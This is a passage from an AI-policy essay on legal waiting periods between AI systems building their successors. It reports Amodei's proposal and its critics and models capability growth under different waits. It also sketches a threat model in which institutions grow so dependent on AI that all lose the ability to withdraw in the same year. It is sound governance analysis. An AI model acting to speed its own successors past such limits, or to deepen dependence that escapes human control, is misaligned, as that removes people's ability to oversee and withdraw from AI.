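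In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes a more specific proposal. His principles for AI legislation include a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building the next AI. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed some training.

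Suppose a law required companies to wait a fixed time before using a new model to build the next one. The length of the wait would make a large difference if each model were 20 per cent more capable than the last, by some measure, and took almost no time to build.

| Wait between models | Models per year | Growth in capability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 114 times |
| 60 days | 6 | About 3 times |
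| 90 days | 4 | About 2 times |

In practice growth would be slower because building a model takes time. But a wait limits how often steps happen and doesn't limit their size. If companies saved up their improvements and made each model 44 per cent more capable, a 90-day wait would allow capability to grow about 4.3-fold a year, in steps more than twice as large. This is the risk in the friction model, where a longer quiet period leads to a larger jump. A rule would also need to limit the size of each step, which requires an agreed way to measure it.

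The wait also has to be long enough for people to do something useful. Ninety days might be enough to test a model and fix some of its faults, but legislatures rarely pass a law that quickly.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Not all the critics think the proposals go too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody yet knows how to make a much more capable system safe, slowing development only postpones the problem.

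In the interview with Patel, Christiano said that slowing down in the middle of very rapid progress would be harmful because AI companies' security is too weak to stop others from stealing their models or methods. If a company paused, a rival might continue with the stolen technology. He thinks companies should pause further progress on their methods now, until they can protect them. If he is right, a waiting period will work much better when companies have improved their security beforehand.

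Slower progress at AI companies also might not slow the handover elsewhere, because insurers, courts and ministries could keep increasing their dependence on existing models. A slower handover alone would not prevent a simultaneous loss either. Suppose dependence in the ten-institution example rises by 2.5 points a year instead of 5. If the limits differ, people have two years between losses in which to react. If every limit is 62.5, all ten institutions still lose the ability to withdraw in the same year, but in year 25 instead of year 13. To prevent this, people would have to use the extra twelve years to make the limits differ, for example by keeping trained staff in some institutions and choosing AI systems with different weaknesses for others.
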